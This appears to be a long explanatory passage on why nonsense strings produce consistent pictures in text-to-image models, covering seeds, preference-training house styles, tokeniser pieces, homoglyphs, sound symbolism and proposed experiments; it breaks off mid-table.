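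### How much of a look comes from the seed?

The largest study of seeds, *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024), combined 22,512 ordinary prompts with each of 1,024 seeds in two older models, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SDXL Turbo, producing about 46 million images. A classifier trained to identify the seed from an image was right more than 99.9% of the time for both models, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

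A person would not see most of what the classifier picks up, and the researchers could not work out which parts of an image it relied on. But some seeds had visible effects. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, certain seeds tended to produce greyscale images whatever the prompt, and others added borders. Seed 50 sometimes put the picture in a photo frame. In SDXL Turbo, some seeds tended to produce a white sky. Seeds also influenced layout, so with the same seed, a horse stayed in about the same place when the prompt named a different kind of horse.

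Most people would count greyscale and framing as style, so a seed can impose a look. The effect seems small on average. The study measured style by recording which visual features occur together in an image, regardless of where they are. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, four images of one prompt from random seeds had an average similarity of 0.98, where 1 is identical. Picking the four most dissimilar seeds lowered it only to 0.97. But there is no matching figure for images from different prompts, so 0.98 could mean either that seeds hardly affect style or that this measure gives almost any two images a high score.

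The prompts in this comparison were also long descriptions, which specify more of the image than a nonsense string does and leave less to the noise. The seed may therefore matter more for "diwoz" than for a paragraph about a dinner party, but the study didn't include any nonsense strings.

### House styles and how training may produce them

A default image is a particular picture that recurs, while a house style is a look that a model gives to all sorts of subjects unless the prompt asks for something else. If a model has a house style, every nonsense string will seem to have a consistent style, but it will be the same one for every string.

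Krea (2026), which sells its own image generators, describes the usual result as "polished, safe, and nice". Its researchers Lee, Millon and colleagues write in *Krea 2 Technical Report* that many systems have converged on a narrow set of default aesthetics. Krea was advertising a solution, so neither statement is independent evidence, but both fit a plausible mechanism.

After general training, many developers tune a model on pictures that people find attractive, or train it to raise a score that predicts what people will prefer. In a common form of this training, the model gains from a higher score r and pays a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. The best possible outcome is then known exactly:

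new probability of an image ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose glossy and matt pictures were equally likely for some prompt, and the glossy ones score 0.2 higher. With β = 0.05 the factor between them is exp(0.2 / 0.05), about 55, and 98% of the pictures come out glossy. (These numbers are invented.) A slight average preference can thus become a near-universal look, especially when the prompt gives no reason to choose anything else.

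*the rise of opinionated models* (2025) quotes Krea's argument for why tuning a model on many people's pooled choices tends to make its images bland. If one person loves fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings, the model produces a compromise that pleases neither. Krea's remedy was to narrow the range further, towards one deliberate taste. According to Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea*, the loss of variety at this stage is intentional. A house style may therefore be a design decision as well as an accident.

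Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) provide the best measurements in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. They trained FLUX.1 with several methods to raise the same predicted preference score, then measured how much of the range of styles the model still covered when prompts named particular styles.

| Version of FLUX.1 | Preference score | Style coverage |
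|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.310 | 0.179 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.130 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.044 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.234 |
| D²-Align, the team's own method | 0.343 | 0.253 |

Flow-GRPO reached the highest preference score but lost three quarters of the style coverage. In one of the team's examples, a prompt for minimalism produced an oily, overworked picture that the scoring model rated high and a human rated low. Preference training doesn't always reduce coverage, which rose under SRPO and D²-Align. The team's own method does best on the benchmark, but this is unsurprising because the team also created the benchmark.

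In their picture comparisons, the model failed to draw "Big Chungus", a well-known internet meme of a fat Bugs Bunny, after training with DanceGRPO, Flow-GRPO or SRPO. These examples are hand-picked, but they suggest that preference training can weaken the link between an odd name and its picture, which would let the house style influence the image more.

The repeated look may come from distillation rather than preference training. Developers often distill a model by training a faster one to imitate it in fewer steps, and this also seems to reduce variety. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, found surprisingly little variation when they sampled the same prompt repeatedly from SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1 schnell, two distilled models. *SliderSpace* (2025) compared SDXL with a distilled version by FID, which measures how far a set of generated images is from real photographs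 (lower is better). The original scored 11.72 and the distilled version 15.52. Steering the distilled version in directions that the researchers had found inside it lowered its score to 12.12, so it could still produce much of the variety that ordinary sampling missed.

None of these studies used nonsense strings, and Midjourney doesn't publish how it trains its models, so the link between preference training and Lady-Birdhead is a guess. The ten default images don't share a single house style. Simonen and colleagues compare some to surrealist and abstract expressionist painting, one to Caspar David Friedrich, and others to fashion photography.

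### An experiment that separates string, seed and model

An experiment can separate the possible causes of a look by varying the string, the seed and the model independently. Generating an image for every combination of ten strings and ten seeds gives 100 images, or 4,950 pairs. Of these pairs, 450 share a string but not a seed, 450 share a seed but not a string, and 4,050 share neither. Repeating this with the same strings and seeds on a second model allows images to be compared across models as well.

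The table gives invented average similarities for three extreme cases, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Pairs compared | The string decides the look | The seed decides the look | The model decides the look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same string, different seeds | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| Different strings, same seed | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Different strings, different seeds | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Different strings, seeds and models | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

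The effect of the string is the similarity of pairs that share only a string and a model, minus the similarity of pairs that share only a model. This is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 when the string determines the look, but 0.79 − 0.78 = 0.01 when the model does, even though the string's pictures are almost as similar to each other in the second case. The seed's effect is calculated the same way, using pairs that share a seed. The model's effect is the similarity within one model minus the similarity across models, which is 0.78 − 0.30 = 0.48 in the last column. The second model is necessary because a similarity of 0.78 can't be interpreted without knowing how the measure scores unrelated pictures.

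Similarity should be calculated for each string separately, because an average over all strings would hide the few whose pictures are unusually consistent. If nine strings have an internal similarity of 0.32 and one has 0.90, the average is 0.38, which would look like a weak effect across all strings. A string has its own look if its pictures have a similarity of 0.80 to each other but only 0.30 to other strings' pictures. If the second figure is 0.78, the model is producing a default image. Purity@1 can't distinguish that case from a string whose pictures have no consistency.

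Each image appears in many pairs, so the 4,950 similarities are not independent, and an ordinary test would overstate the significance of the string effect. A safer test shuffles the string labels among the images that share a seed, recalculates the string effect, and repeats this a thousand times to see how often shuffled labels produce an effect at least as large. Adding an empty prompt to the strings also helps. If the image for "diwoz" resembles the image for the empty prompt at every seed, "diwoz" contributes very little.

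The manual Midjourney study used one seed and one model version for its main set, so nearly all its comparisons were between different strings with the same seed. In the table, such pairs have a value of 0.80 whether the seed or the model determines the look, so the study couldn't separate the two. Fraser's Stable Diffusion 1.5 images already pair every string with every shared seed, so they would be enough to calculate the string and seed effects.

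## Why does a string without meaning to people mean something to the text encoder?

Some strings, such as "wtxmtb" in Stable Diffusion 1.5, produce distinctive pictures that the model's general tendencies can't explain. CLIP's training rewarded any feature of a caption that helped match it with its image, even if that feature wasn't a word. If captions containing a certain run of letters tend to accompany a certain kind of picture, the encoder can learn the link, and a new string with those letters may carry some of that association.

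The feature could still be any of several things. More than one may apply to the same string, and for most well-known strings nobody has worked out which do.

### Pieces of real words

A 2022 article in The Conversation pointed out that "Apoploe", from Daras and Dimakis' bird string, resembles Apodidae, the scientific name of the swift family. In *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, Millière (2022) adds that CLIP's tokeniser splits "Apoploe" into pieces that also begin Apodidae and Ploceidae, the weaver family. If those names often appear in captions of bird photographs, the pieces alone might be enough to evoke birds. Millière offers this only as a possibility and does not test it by trying other strings with the same pieces.

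An article in The Conversation described the explanation as incomplete, partly because removing single letters from a gibberish word changed the images in very specific ways. That observation may support the explanation, because removing one letter can change which merges the tokeniser applies, so the encoder may receive quite different tokens.

Millière also built new strings from words that mean the same thing in several languages. "Uccoisegeljaros" combines parts of the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds, and DALL·E 2 generated images of birds from it. Similar hybrids produced butterflies, lizards and rabbits. These strings are very unlikely to have appeared in any caption, so parts of words can be enough to convey a meaning. The parts don't have to match the tokeniser's. "Voiscellpajaraux" and "oisvogajaro" were made by cutting the same bird words at arbitrary points,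 and they worked just as well.

Some of the strings failed in DALL·E Mini, which has a different tokeniser. "Farpapmaripterling" gave butterflies in DALL·E 2 but mushrooms in DALL·E Mini, while "maripofarterling" gave butterflies in both. This is roughly what we would expect if the pieces the tokeniser produces matter, although the two models also differ in architecture and training data. The evidence is a few sample images per string, with no counts.

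### How the encoder assembles the pieces

A single token rarely means much by itself. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, the vector for "lic" produced a pelican only because the encoder had already combined that token with its neighbours. The picture for a nonsense string therefore depends on how the encoder combines tokens that it may never have processed together.

*Diffusion Lens* (Toker, Orgad and colleagues, 2024) examines this process before it is finished. The image generator normally receives the vectors from the text encoder's last layer. The method instead takes the vectors from an earlier layer, applies the encoder's final normalisation step and generates an image from the result. Repeating this at every fourth layer gives a series of images that show how the meaning develops. The study used two models that are now old, Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a CLIP encoder and DeepFloyd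 with T5.

Simple prompts produced complete pictures at earlier layers. The picture for "A cow" was complete by layer 8, but the one for "A yellow dolphin" took until layer 16. Common animals such as the kangaroo also appeared in early layers, while accurate pictures of uncommon ones, such as the dik-dik (a small antelope), came mostly from the top layers. With T5, the pictures first showed some animal, then the right kind of animal, then the species in the prompt. With CLIP, the first recognisable picture was already close to the final one.

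The experiments used only real words, but the sequence in T5 suggests that the encoder could represent an invented name as "some animal" without adding anything more specific. The images would then consistently show animals, but not always the same species.

### Words from other languages and rare names

Some apparently meaningless strings, such as Fraser's "skogum", "gopis" and "coxen", are words that the encoder has learned but the experimenter didn't know, so no special mechanism is needed to explain them. Millière notes that web-scraped training data usually contains captions in several languages, even if its collectors didn't aim for that.

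This is hard to rule out for any particular string. Fraser concedes that one of the billions of training captions might contain even "snudgeoid".

However, the encoder needs enough captions that link a word or its pieces to pictures. "Kinkku" is an everyday word in Finland, but in Midjourney it produced a default image. Containing most of a familiar word may not be enough either. Simonen and colleagues give "tractoajrte", which starts with six letters of "tractor", as an example of an altered word likely to trigger default images.

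A foreign word usually produces a subject, because most words in captions name things, people or places. The surname of a painter or photographer could produce a style instead.

### Spellings typical of a field or a place

A string can also resemble a whole class of words without containing any of them. Millière calls the use of such strings evocative prompting. Pseudo-Latin species names produced pictures of organisms, which supports Hilton's suggestion about "Apoploe vesrreaitais". Invented drug names, such as "vacyloraxin", worked the same way. Including parts of English words in the pseudo-Latin narrowed the subject. "Watosus swimensis" produced aquatic animals, and "flyosus wingensis" produced flying insects.

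Invented place names had an effect closer to that of a visual style. "Woldenbüchel" produced scenes like a German or Austrian village, and "Valtorigiano" an old Italian town. "Beaussoncour" produced a historic French town in DALL·E 2 but something like 17th-century French portraits in DALL·E Mini. The subject differed between the two models, but both sets of images looked French and historical.

The explanation is plausible but a little too flexible. When "voiscellpajaraux" produced houses instead of birds in DALL·E Mini, Millière suggested that this might still be a success, because a French-looking string had produced French-looking architecture. Since the explanation can fit either birds or houses, testing it requires predictions made before anyone sees the pictures, and preferably people who judge the pictures without knowing the prompt.

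### One letter from another script

*Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest evidence that spelling alone can change how an image looks. Homoglyphs are characters that look alike but have different computer codes, such as the Latin A and the Greek capital alpha. Swapping one for the other changes the tokeniser's input, even though the prompt looks the same to a reader.

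Replacing one letter in a prompt changed the culture DALL·E 2 depicted but not the subject. In "A city in bright sunshine", replacing the first letter with a Greek one produced pictures of traditional Greek architecture, two of which looked like Athens. The Scandinavian Å, which is easier to spot, produced cities by the water that resembled Bergen or Trondheim. In "A photo of an actress", replacing the "o" in "of" with a Korean or Arabic character changed the women's features, clothing and jewellery, and sometimes the art style, towards stereotypes of the corresponding culture.

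To measure the effect in Stable Diffusion 1.5, they generated images from thirty simple prompts with and without the extra character, using the same seeds. They then used CLIP similarity to calculate how much closer the character moved the images to a prompt that named the culture. All five characters had an effect, and the Cyrillic one had the weakest.

They trace the cause to the text encoder. Part of their evidence is that the effect almost disappeared when they retrained only the encoder to treat five look-alike characters as Latin letters. That was bound to happen, because the generator receives the prompt only through the encoder. The encoder's vectors are better evidence. In CLIP, Greek characters were closer than Latin ones to words associated with Greece, with an effect size of 1.81 standard deviations. The effect size was similar for Cyrillic, Arabic and Korean characters and smaller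 (1.07) for letters used in African languages. A CLIP encoder trained on about a hundred languages showed no significant association for any of the five groups of characters.

The likely reason is that CLIP's training captions were mostly English. Non-Latin letters were rare in them and often accompanied pictures from the region where people use that script. This fits well with the finding that the letter ọ, which belongs to both Vietnamese and an alphabet for African languages, shifted DALL·E 2's images towards Vietnam but Stable Diffusion's towards Africa. The letter has no fixed visual meaning, so the association presumably depends on each model's training.

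### Nearby words and blends

A string's vectors may also happen to lie close to those of a real word, for no reason a person could see in the spelling. "Wtxmtb" might be such a case. We can't predict what picture it would produce without knowing how the generator handles vectors that don't belong to any word.

Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, measured this in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They drew 1,000 random pairs from a list of common, easily pictured nouns. For each noun they encoded the prompt "a photo of a …", then mixed the vectors of the two prompts:

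e = r · e_A + (1 − r) · e_B

Here r is the share of noun A, which they chose at random between 0.1 and 0.9. They generated ten images from each mixture. A program counted a noun as present in an image if the CLIP similarity between the noun and the image was above 0.15. They called a pair "blended" if at least two of its ten images contained both nouns. They called it "mixed" if at least two images contained A and at least two contained B, together or separately.

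| Share of A | A present | B present | Blended | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15% | 100% | 14% | 15% |
| 0.3 | 41% | 100% | 35% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 91% | 62% | 86% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 47% | 42% | 47% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 27% | 26% | 27% |

The percentages are shares of pairs, and a noun counts as present if it was detected in at least two of the ten images. This is a lenient criterion, and the detector probably makes mistakes. A noun with a share of only 0.1 still counted as present for 15% to 27% of pairs, but 62% at the midpoint is well above that. Some blends showed both things in one scene, such as a calf in a cave. Others merged them, as when "armour" and "spider" produced an armoured spider.

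If the vectors of a nonsense string behave like these mixtures, a string clearly closest to one word should consistently produce images of that word's subject. A string halfway between two words should produce a hybrid of their subjects, or one subject for some seeds and the other for the rest.

Matsuhira and colleagues then tried actual nonwords. They began with 270 randomly created ones and kept the 242 whose vectors were about equally far from their two nearest nouns. "Broin" lay near "brain" and "bone", and "blour" near "flower" and "flour". A third example, "calve", lay near "calf" and "cave" but is an English verb. Between 55% and 71% of the nonwords gave a blend of the two nouns, depending on how the vectors were converted for Stable Diffusion.

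This is limited evidence about ordinary prompts, because the nonwords went through a separate text encoder instead of CLIP's own. The researchers had trained the separate encoder to work from pronunciation and to place a nonword near similar-sounding words, so "broin" was close to "brain" by design. CLIP's encoder may not place it there. A nonword equally far from two words also doesn't necessarily lie between them, since a vector in a space with hundreds of dimensions can be about equally far from a great many words.

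They also suggest that the start and end tokens determine which concepts blend. In CLIP, the start token can't do this because nothing comes before it, so its vector is the same for every prompt. The end token is a reasonable candidate.

### Sound, or the letters that spell it

Fraser explains words like "crashax" by sound symbolism, the idea that certain sounds suggest certain meanings. In the best-known example, the bouba-kiki effect, most people asked to name a round shape and a spiky one "bouba" or "kiki" call the spiky one "kiki". Fraser's study can't show that a model links sounds to meanings this way, because it measured only how similar each word's pictures were to one another. According to the theory, words beginning with gl- should suggest light, but their score would be the same if their pictures consistently showed coal.

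In *Kiki or Bouba?*, Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023) invented 648 three-syllable words and examined the pictures Stable Diffusion drew from prompts such as "a 3D rendering of a kitaki shaped object". Half of the words, like "kitaki", used only letters for sounds that people find sharp, such as k, t and i. The other half, like "bodubo", used letters for sounds that people find round, such as b, m and o.

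For the score, they added up the CLIP vectors of ten adjectives such as "spiky" and "jagged", and subtracted those of ten adjectives such as "round" and "plump". The result is a direction from round to sharp, and a word's score is how far the average vector of its images points that way. If one picks a sharp word and a round word at random, the sharp word has the higher score 74% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. People noticed the difference too, but not by much. They matched pictures to the right names in 73% of cases for "kiki" and "bouba" themselves and in 55% for the constructed words. (A statistical model gave higher estimates, 89% and 78%, but the raw figures are easier to interpret.)

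The models had no access to sound, so whatever they learned must come from spelling. Alper and Averbuch-Elor say their results don't show whether the models memorised links between letters and shapes or learned something deeper about pronunciation. English vocabulary may be enough to explain the results. When the researchers ranked real nouns by how closely their vectors resembled those of the two groups of invented words, "butterball" and "doughboy" were at the round end and "kite" and "hexagon" at the sharp end.

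More recent work makes the vocabulary explanation more likely. Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef (2025), in *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models*, gave two versions of CLIP pairs of abstract shapes that differed only in having curved or jagged outlines, much as in the human experiments. CLIP matched English adjectives to the right shapes but showed no consistent effect for invented words. They also discuss a Japanese replication of Alper and Averbuch-Elor's method, which found no effect in Japanese models, although Japanese speakers showed the strongest effect of any group in a study of 25 languages. But in Japanese, the supposedly sharp "p" is common in words for round things, such as "pocha-pocha" (chubby), so a model that had learned the regularities of each language's vocabulary would behave this way. However, Alper and Averbuch-Elor report positive results for a multilingual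 image generator in four languages.

*IPA-CLIP* (Matsuhira et al., 2023) compared ordinary CLIP with a version that takes phonetic symbols. The phonetic version captured the similarity in sound between nonwords more accurately, which suggests that ordinary CLIP is not very sensitive to sound.

An experiment with respelled words could distinguish between the two explanations in an image generator. An English reader would pronounce "phibbet" and "fibbet" alike, but "phibbet" differs from "pibbet" by only one letter. If sound matters, the pictures for "phibbet" should resemble those for "fibbet", and if letters matter, they should resemble those for "pibbet". The experiment would need many such triples, shared seeds, and a check of how the tokeniser splits each string, because a shared token could by itself make the pictures similar. Even if the pictures matched by sound, the encoder might have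 learned from spelling alone that "ph" and "f" are interchangeable. Nobody seems to have published this experiment.

The closest evidence comes from models that accept audio. *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2,930 invented words, presented as ordinary spelling, phonetic symbols and synthetic speech. The models had to choose between opposites such as sharp and round. Their average score across the three kinds of input was above the baseline on 13 of 19 pairs of opposites. They did better with audio for size and speed, and better with text for beauty. So the recordings seem to carry some information that the spelling doesn't, and a text encoder doesn't receive recordings.

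### Which mechanism predicts what

The mechanisms differ in what they predict for a picture and in what would count against them.

| Mechanism | What it mostly predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of real words | a subject | other strings with the same pieces give unrelated pictures |
| Foreign word or rare name | a subject, or a look if the name is an artist's | the string is absent from the training captions |
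| Spelling typical of a field or place | a broad class of subject, or a regional or period look | strings with equally typical spelling have no shared effect |
| Letter from another script | a regional look on an unchanged subject | other letters of the script have no such effect |
| Sound or its spelling | a general quality, such as roundness | the quality is no more common than for other invented words |
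| Closeness to other words | a subject, or a blend of two | moving the vectors away from those words leaves the picture unchanged |

### Does the effect survive in newer models?

Nearly all of this evidence on image generators comes from models with CLIP encoders. Some later models, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, still use CLIP alongside T5, according to *Padding Tone* (2025), so a nonsense string still passes through CLIP. There appears to be no published count from 2025 or 2026 of how consistently nonsense strings work in models such as Z-Image, which use a language model instead.

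The indirect evidence points in a different direction for each mechanism. Kaplan and colleagues report that their main results also held in SANA, a generator that uses Google's Gemma language model as its encoder, so a language model also seems to reassemble ordinary words from pieces. Foreign words should work better than before, because the generators in *Lens* could follow French and Chinese prompts after training on English captions. Look-alike letters should have less influence if Struppek and colleagues are right that multilingual training removed the effect.

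Sound symbolism is harder to predict. Alper and Averbuch-Elor found mixed results in text encoders trained without images, while Jeong and colleagues found some sensitivity to it in their multimodal models. But answering a question with "sharp" or "round" is a different task from supplying vectors to an image generator.

Another, more general reason to expect a change is that CLIP's text encoder learned directly from pairs of captions and images, so it could pick up purely visual coincidences, such as a run of letters that was common on one website whose pictures all looked alike. A language model trained on text has much less opportunity to do so. "Woldenbüchel" looks German in text as well, so that kind of effect should survive. A string like "wtxmtb" is more likely to lose its link to a particular kind of picture, unless the generator learned that link during its own training. Running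 Fraser's 354 strings through Z-Image would be a simple way to test this prediction.

### When a product rewrites the prompt

If a product uses a language model to expand prompts, that model may give a made-up word a meaning before the text encoder receives the prompt. It could replace "a broomix" with an ordinary English description of an enchanted broom with a face. It could also correct the word to "broomstick", or put it in quotation marks, which might make it appear as lettering in the picture.

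Rewriting the prompt could make images either more or less consistent. If the language model writes the same description every time, or the product reuses one description for several images, even a string that means nothing to the image model will produce images with a stable subject and look. If the language model writes a new description for each image, a string that gave consistent results without rewriting may stop doing so.

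No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured this for nonsense strings. It would be straightforward to measure with an open model that lets the user turn the rewriter off and read what it wrote. A researcher would use the same seeds to generate images from the bare string, the rewritten prompt, and the rewritten prompt with the string deleted. If deleting the string makes no difference, the picture comes from the description the rewriter added. Repeating the rewriting several times would show how much the descriptions vary.

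## When does an unfamiliar string act as a style, and when as a subject?

Most of the well-documented nonsense words produce subjects. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" gave birds, "snudgeoid" gave robots and "crashax" gave off-road vehicles. "Broomix" differs because its sixteen pictures shared the look of a Franco-Belgian comic as well as a character. If invented words can work as styles, that look should remain when "broomix" is added to a prompt for a pelican.

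Fraser's study can't show whether it would, because every string went into the same prompt, "a …", where English puts a noun. The scoring also favours subjects. If a string reliably gave muted colours and a grainy texture but didn't affect the subject, the seed would determine the subject, since the prompt has no other noun, and the sixteen pictures might show a street, a face, a bowl of fruit and so on. CLIP would probably match each of them to some other string's street or face, and the string would get a low score. A search for perfect scores would therefore tend to miss pure styles. Among the beginnings, gl- had the lowest average score (0.273, against 0.473 for cr-), and Fraser suggests that ideas like "glow" may evoke a diffuse look rather than an object. This is a guess, but gl- words would be a sensible place to look for strings that act as styles.

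### Keeping the string and changing the subject

The working definition of style suggests that a string acts as a style if its effect persists when the named subject changes. To test this, one could generate "a pelican, broomix", "a kitchen, broomix" and "a bridge, broomix", and compare each with a picture made from the same seed and prompt without "broomix". The test also needs other nonsense strings for comparison, since any unfamiliar word might alter a picture in some general way.

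Persistence alone doesn't make a string a style, because the kind of change matters too. Adding "umbrella" to all three prompts would have a persistent effect, but nobody would call an umbrella a style.

| What happens as the named subject changes | The string acts as |
|---|---|
| The named subject appears, with the same change in colour, line or texture each time | a style |
| The named subject appears, with the same extra object each time | a second subject |
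| The string's own subject replaces the named one | the subject |
| The changes have nothing in common | noise |

Mixed results are likely. A comic-book pelican holding a broom would belong in the first two rows at once.

Nobody seems to have published this test for nonsense words with proper controls. The closest attempt, AI Weirdness' informal *My favorite nonexistent painter*, used CLIP+VQGAN, an early technique that repeatedly adjusts an image to improve its CLIP match with the prompt. The author invented a painter called Carmine Nottyors and asked for "Internet Infrastructure", "Cathedral of the giants" and "Sheep in Pasture" by her. The pictures seemed to have a distinct style, different from the styles of a second invented painter, Picov Andropov, and Toni Carmine Salerno, the most similar real name the author could find. To check whether the generator treated any unrecognised name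 this way, the author also tried "Sheep in Pasture by Anonymous", which looked clearly different.

The post shows only one picture for most of these prompts, and the person judging the pictures knew which name was used for each. "Anonymous" is also a poor control, because it filled the picture of internet infrastructure with white masks, presumably those of the hacker group. "Carmine" is a common first name and a red pigment, so the painter's name isn't meaningless. The post still has the best published example of an invented name whose look appears to persist across subjects.

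The evidence on single letters is more systematic. Struppek and colleagues added one non-Latin character to prompts such as "A small town", keeping the character the same while changing the subject. Ten prompts described people, ten described buildings, and ten described other things that vary with culture, such as food and clothing. The Arabic character shifted all three groups towards the expected culture, but the Greek one mainly affected buildings, so a character's effect may persist only partly across subjects. The researchers compare the characters to adjectives.

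Greek columns could raise the researchers' CLIP-based score as easily as a Greek palette could. Some characters changed only the colour scheme or the surroundings. These effects are the closest to style, and the researchers found them hard to quantify.

Whether an unfamiliar string acts as a style or a subject might depend on its position in the prompt, on competition from nouns the model knows, or on how weak its signal is. Nearly all the direct evidence about position and competition comes from real names and ordinary words. The weak-signal explanation is mostly inference.

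### Position in the sentence

Captions often name an artist after "by" or "in the style of". A model trained on enough such captions could learn that whatever follows these words affects the look of the picture, and might then treat "broomix" there like the name of an unknown painter. If so, it should treat "broomix" as a subject in the prompt "a broomix" and as a style in "a pelican in the style of broomix".

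In *Design Guidelines for Prompt Engineering Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Liu and Chilton (2021) tested phrasing in the same early type of generator. They combined 12 subjects with 12 styles and phrased each combination in nine ways, from "love in the style of abstract art" to just "love abstract art". Two people with backgrounds in art viewed the nine pictures for each combination in random order and marked any that were much better or worse than the rest. The phrasings did not differ significantly (p = 0.55), and Liu and Chilton advise users to concentrate on keywords. If "love abstract art" works as well as the full phrase, then the words "abstract art" are enough to produce the style, and placing them after "in the style of" adds little.

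This is a weak null result. The two annotators agreed about as often as chance would predict (Cohen's kappa was 0.0013, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so their judgements could easily have missed a real difference. They also judged quality, not whether each word became the subject or the style.

Another of Liu and Chilton's experiments shows that a word in the style position can still bring in a subject. Mola is a brightly coloured Latin American folk art and also a fish. With "mola" in the style position, every picture had a mostly blue, watery palette, and many of the subjects turned partly into fish, including the man in "man in the mola style". The position may still have had some effect, since the fish were stylised rather than photographic. The generator was also unusually prone to drawing animals, because its image network was trained on a collection with many animal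 categories. "Dark academia", an internet aesthetic, often produced a cartoon character with green hair, possibly because of the anime *My Hero Academia*.

Newer models also provide evidence that putting a name after "in the style of" isn't enough to make it act as a style. In *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images*, Su, Shechtman and colleagues (2025) inserted real artists' names into prompts such as "A picture of the ocean in the style of …". In Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, the names often had little or no effect, even in prompts this simple. They suspect that the developers had filtered the training data. For a name to act as a style, the model must also have learned something about it, or at least about its pieces.

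The phrase "in the style of" might still push a picture towards painting in general, whatever string follows it. Every nonsense string would then seem to have a style, but always the same one. The pictures made with the names of two invented painters on AI Weirdness looked different from each other, which is a small piece of evidence against this.

A string's position is also difficult to isolate in models that use CLIP. *Padding Tone* kept the end token's vector and replaced the prompt's other vectors with uninformative ones. In Stable Diffusion 2, the pictures matched the prompt almost as well, with the CLIP score falling from 0.33 to 0.31. In SDXL, the score fell from 0.34 to 0.30. The encoder therefore mixes the subject words with the style words before the generator receives anything.

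Pseudo-words also leave it unclear whether position makes a string act as a style. A pseudo-word is a new token embedding that a program fits to example images. To capture a style, *An Image is Worth One Word* (2022) fitted the pseudo-word inside prompts of the form "A painting in the style of …". The resulting pseudo-words carried styles, but the fitting always put them in the style position, so it's unclear how much the position contributed. One way to find out would be to use one as a noun, in "a photo of a …". The equivalent experiment for nonsense strings would move the same string between the noun position and the style position. No published study seems to have done this, so the idea that position can turn a subject into a style remains an inference.

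### What a known noun leaves open

The competition hypothesis is that a known noun fixes what the picture shows, so an unfamiliar string can influence only what the noun leaves open. "Pelican" determines the beak and wings and makes water likely, but it allows any palette, brushwork or lighting. The prompt "a broomix" has no other noun, so the string has to supply the subject. Cross-attention makes this hypothesis plausible, because a token that closely matches an image region leaves smaller weights for the other tokens.

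By the same reasoning, an unfamiliar string should supply the subject when the prompt specifies only a style. DALL·E 2's bird string did this, producing flying creatures in whatever style the prompt specified. If the prompt specifies both a subject and a style, an unfamiliar string should have little effect.

Su and colleagues provide direct evidence that the rest of the prompt matters, at least for real artists' names. They generated pictures with and without the name from the same seed and measured the CLIP similarity between them. High similarity means the name made little difference. They used simple prompts, which contained one short description, and complex prompts from Midjourney users, which often included other style words. For example, one complex prompt for a zodiac sign as a cat ends with "realistic 3d render attention to details hyper realistic".

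| Model | Similarity with and without the name, simple prompts | Complex prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.520 | 0.643 |
| SDXL | 0.571 | 0.738 |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.632 | 0.816 |

In all three models, the artist's name made less difference in a complex prompt than in a simple one, and the pictures were less like the artist's real work. In SDXL, their similarity to it fell from 0.570 with simple prompts to 0.476 with complex ones. Each additional name had less effect than the one before. With simple prompts in SDXL, pictures with one artist's name and pictures with two had a similarity of 0.711, and a third name raised the figure to 0.782.

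This pattern fits the competition hypothesis, but it doesn't show what the words compete over. The complex prompts are longer, describe the subject in more detail and name more styles, and any of these differences could weaken the effect of a name. Adding only subject words to one set of prompts and only style words to another would help separate these explanations. If competition works as described, the style words should weaken an artist's name much more than the subject words do.

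For unfamiliar strings, the evidence supports only half of the hypothesis. When Simonen and colleagues put unfamiliar terms into longer prompts, Midjourney mostly drew the words it recognised. In Struppek and colleagues' experiment, the Greek letter changed the architecture, but the picture still showed a city. So pictures do tend to keep the subject that a known noun names. To show that the noun also changes the string's role, someone would have to generate pictures from the same string with and without the noun.

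Some nouns are also much more likely than others to remain the subject of a picture. In another experiment, Liu and Chilton crossed 51 subjects with 31 styles and had annotators rate how well each picture showed both. Concrete subjects such as "ocean" and "house" scored higher than abstract ones (the correlation between concreteness and rating was 0.62). "Progress" sometimes disappeared from the picture, as did "website" when combined with styles from before computers. An unfamiliar string should therefore act as a style more reliably next to "house" than next to "progress", where it might become the subject instead.

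A known noun doesn't always prevent a second subject, either. The man in the mola style was still partly a fish, and most of Matsuhira and colleagues' equal mixtures of two nouns produced pictures containing both. "Broomix" may well contain the token "broom", so "a pelican, broomix" could produce a pelican next to a broom. Competition better explains strings whose associations are too vague or weak to add an object.

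### A weak signal, enlarged by guidance

Colour and texture can change by degrees, but an object such as a robot is either in the picture or not. A small shift in the conditioning might therefore change colour and texture before it is strong enough to specify an object. If so, strings that shift the conditioning slightly would act as styles, and those that shift it more would act as subjects.

Guidance multiplies a string's effect even when the prompt also contains a familiar noun. Let P be the prompt "a pelican" and B the prompt "a pelican, broomix", both applied to the same noisy latent. The prediction without a prompt is the same for both, so it cancels out of the difference between the guided results, e_P and e_B:

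e_B − e_P = w[e(B) − e(P)]

Suppose two numbers could describe the string's effect, one for how strongly it pushes the image's colour and texture and one for how strongly it pushes the image towards a particular object. With invented values, the string adds 0.10 to each number, a change of colour becomes visible when the first reaches 0.5, and an object appears when the second reaches 1.0.

| Guidance weight | Push on appearance | Push towards an object | Visible result |
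|---|---|---|---|
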